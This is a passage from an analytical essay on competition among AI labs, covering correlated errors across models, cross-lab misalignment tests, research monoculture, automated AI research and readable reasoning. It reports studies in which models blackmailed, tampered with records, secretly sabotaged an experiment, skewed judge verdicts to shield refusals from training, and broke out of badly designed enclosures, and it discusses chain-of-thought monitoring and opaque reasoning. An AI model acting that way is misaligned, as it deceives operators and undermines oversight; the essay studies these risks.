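Both corrections treat all questions as equally hard, but models can fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest question on an exam. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) accounted for question difficulty, using the same leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

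However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a set of hard questions. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlation between them was little more than noise. It reappeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

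Why models fail on the same questions makes little difference for containment, because if every system fails on a problem, none of them can help with it. But the reason matters a great deal for industry structure, because if the questions are simply hard, labs with different methods would probably fail on them too.

Models are also more likely to give some wrong answers than others. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how often two wrong answers to a question would match by chance. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question, and based the estimate for each pair on the other 36 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs still scored about 0.14. This is a much smaller effect than 60% against 33%, and question difficulty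 may account for part of it, since the correction uses each model's overall error rate.

Comparing models two at a time can also hide the failures that every model shares, which matter most for containment. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3%. The common fault in the table has the same effect. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, all the models failed on 7.9% of the tasks.

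Chen also found that errors are only slightly less correlated between labs than within one. In a pool of 15 models, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Kim and colleagues similarly found that sharing a company raised the rate of matching errors by only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Going from one lab to four therefore seems to make errors slightly more independent, but not nearly as independent as the 0.01% calculation requires.

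The test format may exaggerate some of this similarity. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that differences in overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time, the patterns mostly disappeared.

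Forecasting avoids that problem and allows a comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The people answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of eight models on 62 tasks. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, and their errors also had little in common with those of the other eight models.

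### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models from different labs also tend to give similar answers when there is no right one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. In their main comparison of 25 models, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%.

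The main weakness is that Jiang and colleagues had no suitable baseline. They compared these figures with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's answers to the same request passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, so neither can show whether people favor the same metaphor.

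Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose open-ended answers had similar meanings shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers differed in meaning. A better predictor of shared errors was how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which reflects common patterns in the text. Pairs with the fewest common patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most. Labs that want a second model to catch the first one's mistakes might therefore choose badly if they only check whether the two express different ideas. These results provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

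### Models from several labs in the same scenarios

Tests of misaligned behaviour are closer to the danger people worry about. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models autonomy in simulated companies and put obstacles in the way of their goals. Models from every major provider it tested sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail or corporate espionage. *Propensity Inference* (2026) later confirmed in different simulations that threats to a model and conflicts with its goals make unauthorised actions more common.

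A follow-up shows more clearly how labs differ. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran models from six labs through several new simulations, with 20 runs per model in each of these three:

- **Sabotage.** An agent at an AI lab has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers have overruled it.
- **Fraud.** The founder of a failed startup asks an agent to tidy up company records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to him.
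- **Leak.** An agent finds evidence that its own developer is about to publish a misleading safety result.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which one recent model from each lab misbehaved.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with it | Tampered with records | Leaked confidential information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
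| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Every lab's model interfered with the experiment in some runs, but only Gemini regularly hid what it had done. In the fraud scenario, if each of the six models handled the founder's request once, at least one would almost certainly tamper with the records, because DeepSeek V4 did so every time. At these rates, though, all six would tamper in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly because Claude rarely did. Having several labs therefore increases the risk if one dishonest agent is enough to do the damage, but reduces it if an honest agent can report the tampering.

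Another experiment found a fault mainly in Claude models. Labs often have one model judge another's behaviour, then use the verdicts in training. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every case the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct verdict was that it had not followed the instructions. The researchers told the judges that the correct verdict would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong verdict between 62% and 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, which suggests that it was trying to protect behaviour it approved of.

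If a Claude agent sabotaged training for ethical reasons, a Claude judge might therefore cover for it, while a judge from another lab would be more likely to report it. Goel and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in ordinary grading, where judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

The differences between labs may be smaller than these figures suggest. Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it repeatedly on certain models, so a low score may just mean they didn't find a version that would make that model misbehave. All the refusals in the judging experiment came from a Claude model and concerned AI welfare and opposition to mass surveillance, causes that Claude models tend to defend. Other labs' models might skew their verdicts for other causes.

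Models from one lab can also differ as much as models from different labs. In the fraud scenario, Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered with records in 13 runs and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in none. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured the share of emails that were misaligned, such as proposals to collude, when models ran simulated businesses. The rate averaged 15% for five Anthropic models, 12% for four Google models and 11% for three OpenAI models. Rates typically varied by about 10 percentage points among models from the same lab, so the small gaps between these averages could easily be due to chance.

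Labs that share a method can still reach different levels of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) uses a set of safety tests to compare three models with similar capability scores. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 on the safety tests, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Differences in the labs' safety efforts probably explain part of that range, although the models also differ in age and purpose.

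### Data, methods or copying?

The remedy for shared faults depends on their cause. If models share faults because they learn from the same web text, adding more labs won't make the models much more varied. If the cause is a common training method, a lab with a different method would help. If the cause is training on one another's outputs, labs could become more independent by guarding their outputs better.

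Some evidence suggests that models are alike because they share training data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four labs on the features of 300 writing systems. The models overstated and understated the same features by similar amounts, which the study attributes to text from the same global web. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured which outcomes models prefer and found that these preferences become more alike as models get larger. It suggests overlapping training data as a possible cause. Shared preferences are more worrying than shared mistakes about scripts, because a model's preferences affect what it tries to do. But the labs also share methods and may have trained on one another's text, and neither result rules out these causes.

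Jo and colleagues isolated the effect of method in a much simpler setting by training 57 small models on the same data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and the rest used other methods. When the analysis included the other models, the random forests' errors were clearly correlated with one another. Every model had the same data, so the shared method must have contributed to this. Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models tended to make more similar mistakes, and that this link was stronger after training to follow instructions. Replacing the transformer with a different design, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make models more varied. Later training may therefore matter more than the network's design.

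Copying is the hardest cause to trace because labs rarely disclose it. Jiang and colleagues list training on AI-written text as one possible reason that models from different labs give similar answers. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case in Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A direct connection or an error in the leaderboard's data is a much more likely explanation for agreement that close than ordinary convergence.

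To separate the causes properly, a lab would have to train several large models that differ in only one respect, which would be very expensive. Goel and colleagues add that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

### Can one lab's safety work help the others?

When labs' systems are alike, a remedy from one lab is more likely to work at the others. Suppose a remedy halves the risk at each of four identical labs, from 10% to 5%, but would be useless at labs with different methods. The chance of at least one failure is then 5% with identical labs and 34% with varied, independent ones. The chance that all four fail, however, is 5% with identical labs and only 0.01% with varied ones.

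Safety tests seem to transfer well from one lab's models to another's. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, in which a Claude-based agent held more than a thousand long simulated conversations with each model. Anthropic had to change its tools very little, though they didn't work with OpenAI's o3-pro.

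In Anthropic's tests, every model except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and every model occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to help with dangerous requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Bowman and colleagues add that OpenAI's results taught Anthropic about limitations in Claude.

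According to VentureBeat, both labs found in the exercise that reasoning models resist attempts to get around their safeguards better than general chat models do. But Bowman and colleagues found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, was also fairly willing to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5, which it launched soon after the tests, was substantially less sycophantic. Anthropic's findings probably had little to do with that, because OpenAI had so little time to act on them.

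There is less evidence that remedies transfer from one lab's models to another's. Lynch and colleagues tried to fix the biased judges by defining more precisely what counted as following instructions. Wrong verdicts by Claude Mythos Preview fell from 86% to 7%, and other labs' models made almost none. But Mythos gave no usable verdict 76% of the time, mostly because it refused to judge. When the researchers instead let judges formally decline, Claude models usually did so, while GPT-5.5 never did and gave the correct verdict 87% of the time. The same change can therefore have very different side effects on different labs' models. Both remedies changed only the instructions, and one that required retraining the model would be a harder test. Anthropic has reported substantial progress in training Claude not to blackmail people in its original scenarios, but Lynch and colleagues did not try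 that training on other labs' models.

Sharing tests could create a new kind of correlated failure. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool in which one AI model plays the people and software in a scenario while researchers watch how another behaves. Anthropic tested 14 frontier models with it at launch, and by the release of *Petri 2.0* (2026) the UK's AI Security Institute had adopted it. Anthropic has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that rival labs will trust its results. If all the labs come to rely on it, a fault it misses could go unnoticed at every one.

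The choice of auditor model can cause such a miss. Lynch and colleagues had Petri's auditor judge refusals like those in the judging experiment, with the same warning about how its verdict would affect training. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in all ten runs, and GPT-5.4 gave it in none. Labs could reduce this risk cheaply by repeating each audit with a competitor's model.

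## How rivalry steers research towards one method

Competition may be one reason the labs share a method, and so one reason their models go wrong in similar ways. Some prominent researchers think this method will never produce general intelligence. If they are right, the labs' shared focus on it would be fairly safe for now. If the method does work, that focus could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the method is harder or easier to make safe than the designs the labs neglect.

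### Why competitors copy one another

Suppose an untested design would cost $5 billion to try, has a 10% chance of working, and would earn the industry $100 billion if it did. The expected gain is $10 billion, so the design is worth trying for the industry as a whole. But rivals can copy a success within months. A lab that expects to keep only 30% of the gain would spend $5 billion for an expected return of $3 billion, so it will probably spend the money on a bigger version of what it already has.

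A lab without rivals would keep the whole $100 billion, but the new design would also displace its old one. If $60 billion of the gain replaced profits the lab would have made anyway, its expected return would be $4 billion, and it wouldn't try the design either. Economists call this the replacement effect. A startup has no old profits to lose, but it rarely has the $5 billion needed to try the design.

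*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) collects several economic models of this problem. In one, by Bryan and Lemus, each discovery builds on earlier ones, and competing firms crowd into the research that pays soonest and neglect work that would be worth more later.

Chips and software also favour the existing design. By the 1980s, researchers had many of the main ideas behind deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They could not apply these ideas at scale until the 2010s, partly because they first needed the graphics chips that companies developed for video games. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, named this the hardware lottery. Klinger and colleagues explain that once deep learning became dominant, it attracted money for more data and better infrastructure, which made it still more attractive. A new design has to compete with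 transformers on chips and code that engineers have spent years tuning for transformers.

Benchmarks add to the pressure because they let investors and customers compare labs directly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the record on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's response that its model reached 38.3% with two extra settings, up from 7.8% in the official test. A lab that cares this much about one score will find it hard to spend two years on a design that at first scores well below rivals' models.

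A lab that is behind has some reason to gamble on a different method, since it is unlikely to win by doing the same thing as its rivals later and with less money. Meta seems to have done the opposite. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, had started a project there on "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict the results of actions and choose actions accordingly. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg supported the project, but conditions became less favourable as Meta turned to catching up with competitors. LeCun left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs.

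This is LeCun's own account, and as a founder he has reasons to describe his former employer as short-sighted. It is still the clearest case of rivalry pushing a different method out of a large lab. The method survived, and investors will back an alternative. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, the largest seed round in European history. That is about half a day of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan for 2026.

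### Measurements of narrowing

Klinger and colleagues measured how varied AI research was up to August 2020. They started from 1.84 million papers on a public repository, picked out those about AI, and sorted the words in their abstracts into 557 usable topics. One of their measures of diversity multiplies the shares of every two topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

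Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research, and the distance dᵢⱼ is large when topics i and j rarely appear in the same paper. For two unrelated topics at distance 1, an even split gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a 90–10 split gives 0.18. An even split between two closely related topics at distance 0.2 gives only 0.1.

By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. A second measure, which uses only the shares, showed much the same pattern. A third, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier. So the deep learning boom at first broadened the field, as researchers applied the technique to vision, language and robotics.

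Papers with a company among the authors were less varied than other papers on every measure, in repeated samples of 1,000 from each group. Companies concentrated on language, vision, advertising and using graphics chips more efficiently. They did less work on symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, and on AI's social effects.

But selling products may not be the cause of this narrowness. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published, companies were still narrower on the two measures that use topic shares, but only three of the twelve estimates for those measures were more than twice their standard error. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. Perhaps working at the front of a fast-moving field narrows an organisation's research whether or not it sells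 products.

More recent evidence points the same way but is less specific. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared which terms papers use and in what proportions. After 2022, the diversity of terms hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but computer science papers grew more alike, which the study attributes to the discipline concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Papers in health and life sciences also grew more alike, although those fields have no race to build a frontier model, so rivalry between labs can't be the only cause.

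Both studies count topics in published papers, but a paper's topic is a poor indicator of its method. A paper on robots and a paper on proteins may use the same transformer. Published papers also become a less reliable guide to the labs' work if competition makes the labs more secretive. One reason Klinger and colleagues gave for why companies used to publish so freely was that the technology giants mostly operated in adjacent markets. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now sell the same kind of product to the same customers, so that reason largely no longer applies.

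### Is the shared method a dead end?

LeCun calls the industry a "monoculture". Investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence, which LeCun dismissed as "complete BS" in April 2026 (Brown University, 2026). François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, made a similar charge in 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years because language models drew funding away from other designs (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). By December 2025, Chollet was making a narrower claim, that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*).

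If they are right, rivalry may have accidentally made the world safer, because labs afraid to depart from their competitors' approach would be spending vast sums on a method that cannot produce the most dangerous systems.

Chollet's own benchmark is a fair test of this. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. At its launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Later scores come from Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The last column gives results with software that suits one developer's models and lets them keep their earlier reasoning.

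| Model | Standard set-up | Developer-specific set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this partly by writing down the rules of each game as it worked them out and planning with them. Those rules are a simple world model, which LeCun says the industry's approach lacks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) sees this as vindicating his long-held view that AI needs symbolic world models. He also points out that outsiders know little about how the system works, so OpenAI may have changed its method more than it has revealed. But if labs can add world models to the method they share, that method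 is not a dead end.

The mathematical record is even harder to reconcile with the claim. In August 2026, an internal version of Astra solved ten well-known open problems, using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000 in total. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had failed to solve other major problems, including every Millennium Prize problem it tried. Three months later, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

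*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 372 papers as containing clever new ideas that mathematicians could put to all sorts of uses once they understood them. This challenges the sceptical view that these systems just recombine what people already know. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses. The organisers of ARC-AGI are building a fourth test, planned for early 2027 and aimed at what they call the invention gap.

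LeCun has not changed position. Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, he wrote that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since there were still no cars that can drive themselves anywhere and no robots to match an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He has a point about robots. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in a November test with a simulated humanoid, none of nine frontier models got any laundry into a washing machine, and they put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. Some of this weakness lies outside the models. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success rate at standing bottles upright from five in ten to ten in ten.

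Physical clumsiness is poor protection against catastrophe, because an AI system doesn't need hands to break into computers or tell a terrorist how to grow a pathogen. LeCun has "zero concerns" about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them, inside badly designed enclosures. His explanation is compatible with the case against racing, because a hurried lab is more likely to design an enclosure badly.

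The shared method might still stall short of general intelligence. Chollet's 2025 statement was about pretraining, and much of the progress since may have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Marcus suspects that the newest models do best where a computer can check the answer, and mathematics is the extreme case. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that its closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended real world. But anyone who relied on such a stall for safety in March, when the scores were below 1%, would have had about six months before a model passed 99%.

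### The race to automate AI research

A method that works best on checkable problems is well suited to AI research, because engineers can run the code and measure whether the new model is better. Automating this research could make a short lead last and also help a lab find a better method.

The incentive grows as automation proceeds. If AI does a fraction f of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

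1/(1 − f)

Automating 26% of the work makes research 1.35 times as fast. Going from 26% to 36% adds only about 16% to that speed, but going from 80% to 90% doubles it, from 5 to 10 times the original speed. If two labs are close today, one could therefore get far ahead by automating the last parts of the work slightly sooner.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and work that Claude leads still takes time. But the estimate is fairly consistent with the company's August Risk Report, in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

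Claude's judgement has improved as well as its output. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Romero notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said the largest model in the family had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller one.

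Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's strong results to computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. On November 29, The News International published an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

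The two statements could both be true if automation improved quickly between them, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely for any AI help with building AI. They could also have been meant for different audiences, since a lab wants investors and recruits to think that its research is accelerating, and regulators to think that it isn't. The October account is more useful because it includes figures. It also suggests a limit, since faster coding shortens only part of the process if experiments have to wait for chips.

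Anthropic described the danger in June 2026, when it set out a scenario in which AI improves itself as fast as computing power allows. It said one of its greatest uncertainties was whether anyone could keep such systems aligned. According to The Decoder, rare faults could compound from one generation of AI to the next until people lost control. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down, but it continued to automate its research.

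Automation could also end rivalry's tendency to keep labs on one method. Few labs will risk trying an unproven design when it takes a team of scarce experts a year. If AI agents can try a hundred such designs in the background, exploring alternatives will take less of those experts' time. If one of the designs works, every lab would have the same reason to switch to it quickly.

### Would a replacement be safer?

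Much of the labs' safety work would not carry over if they switched to a new design. Researchers have built tests, monitors and misuse filters for systems that take in and produce text, and they have years of experience of how those systems go wrong. A new design would start with few of these safeguards and little of this experience, and the first lab to use it might have a lead of a few months to exploit.

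LeCun expects world models to be better at predicting the results of their own actions. This foresight would help a system avoid accidents, but it would help a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal just as much. The case for symbolic designs being safer is stronger, because people can in principle read and correct an explicit rule, which they can't do with one weight among trillions.

Replacing the shared method might also change the industry's structure. That method needs so many chips that only a few companies can afford to lead, and outsiders can see the data centres. A much more efficient method would spread dangerous capabilities to far more people and make any limit on computing power easier to evade. Small systems already do well on narrow puzzles. In the 2026 ARC Prize, the best entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03%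 a year earlier. Anyone can download its software and run it offline. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public version. These systems target one kind of puzzle and are a long way from an efficient general method, but they show that scale isn't the only way to get a high score.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out their reasoning, so a monitor can read it and may catch a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. The text doesn't always show accurately how the model reached its answer, but few proposed designs offer anything as convenient to monitor.

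Competition could gradually make AI models' reasoning unreadable. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not a person could follow the steps, and every token costs money, so training can favour shorthand. A lab could then let the model reason without words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the lists of numbers that pass between a transformer's layers can hold thousands of times as much. A model that fed those lists back into itself might reason faster, but nobody could read its reasoning.

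GPT-6 Astra shows signs of the first stage. It developed its own shorthand to track the state of ARC-AGI-3 games, with entries such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". A person who knows the game can probably decode this, but it already differs noticeably from ordinary English.

The gap between Astra's scores in the two set-ups of the same test looks more worrying, but it doesn't show that unreadable reasoning works better than readable reasoning. In the standard set-up, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In the other, software preserved what ARC Prize calls Astra's "opaque reasoning state", and the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. A lab that competes on scores and price will prefer the second. But "opaque" may mean only that outsiders can't read the reasoning, while OpenAI's staff can. The gain could also come entirely from better memory,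 in which case keeping the full reasoning in plain English would work just as well. To find out, testers would have to compare preserved reasoning in readable and unreadable forms. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% in the standard set-up suggests that a model can score well with notes alone.

Rivalry has already made models' reasoning less visible to outsiders. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, since a rival could train on the text. OpenAI also said it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning itself, which gives a lab a reason to keep it readable internally. A lab would be under much more pressure to give up readable reasoning if a competitor released a better model that reasoned without words. A common rule requiring readable reasoning would be easy to adopt while every leading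 lab's models still have it, but much harder once one lab has gained a lead by giving it up.

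## Evidence from other industries and earlier technology races

Nobody can rerun the AI industry with a different number of labs, but economists have compared how carefully similar people or firms in other fields worked under different amounts of competition. The effect of competition on care varies between fields and even within them.

### Scientists who fear a rival

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology because few other sciences measure the quality of work so objectively. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The first team to publish a shape gets the most attention.

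They couldn't observe how worried each team was about rivals, so they predicted how often other researchers would cite a protein's structure, using what scientists knew about the protein beforehand, such as its species and how many papers already discussed it. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The chance of a race between teams was about 10% for promising proteins and 6% for unpromising ones. Teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years. The quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

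Adjusting for protein size, which predicts well how hard a structure is to solve, shrank the quality gap by only a tenth, so difficulty probably explains little of it. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded consortia that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have little reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining gap between the consortia and other researchers to competition. It amounts to 0.4 standard deviations in quality and over four months in time. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the consortia may race a little too.

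However, structures that actually ended up in a race were almost exactly as good as those that didn't. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, so a team can rush because of a competitor that never appears or lose to one it never knew about. This is plausible, but it means that the evidence that competition affects quality depends on indirect measures of competition.

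A survey experiment avoids that problem by assigning the competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those told that a rival was likely. But planned quality checks fell by only 3.4%. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers. People may be reluctant to admit to cutting corners, even in an anonymous survey, so the true effect on checks could be larger.

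The prize for publishing first in science is fairly modest. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention. Scientists therefore seem to hurry even when losing is far from ruinous, unlike in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the winner takes everything.

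Later teams corrected most of the mistakes by solving the same structures again. Each structure costs about $120,000 to solve, and the repeated work has cost an estimated $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971. Researchers could afford to fix these mistakes, but it would have been cheaper for the first teams to slow down.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. A driver whose car pollutes too much wants a garage that will pass it anyway, and a garage that fails the car risks losing the driver's repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee.

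Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. On average 93% of cars passed, so with one more rival nearby, about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed.

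That is a small effect, but several comparisons suggest that it comes from cheating to keep customers:

- **Garages with no customers to lose.** Police departments, utilities and universities run stations that test only their own vehicles. Nearby rivals did not make these stations more lenient.
- **Cars that are easier to cheat on.** A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, and the rules made this trick easier for cars from before 2001. Each rival raised their pass rate by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars.
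- **New garages.** Newcomers, most of which close within two years, responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established garages did.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half of these markets have only one firm. When a competitor entered, the share of older cars that passed the pollution test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut the failure rate by about half. Pass rates began to rise two quarters before the competitor opened, probably because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

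Cheating increased most when a market went from one firm to two. Further competitors added little, and some evidence suggests that beyond a certain number they reduce cheating, much as in Polborn's model, where two labs are the worst case. This could explain the small effect in New York, where a garage with no rival within 0.2 miles often has several within a few miles. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied Bennett's method to Santiago, which has many stations.

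Air pollution rose by about 20% in the Chilean markets that gained a competitor. Some of that rise may have come from growth in the number of cars, because the government mostly added competitors where that number had grown. But the number of cars grows gradually, and the study compares the periods before and after the date a new station opened.

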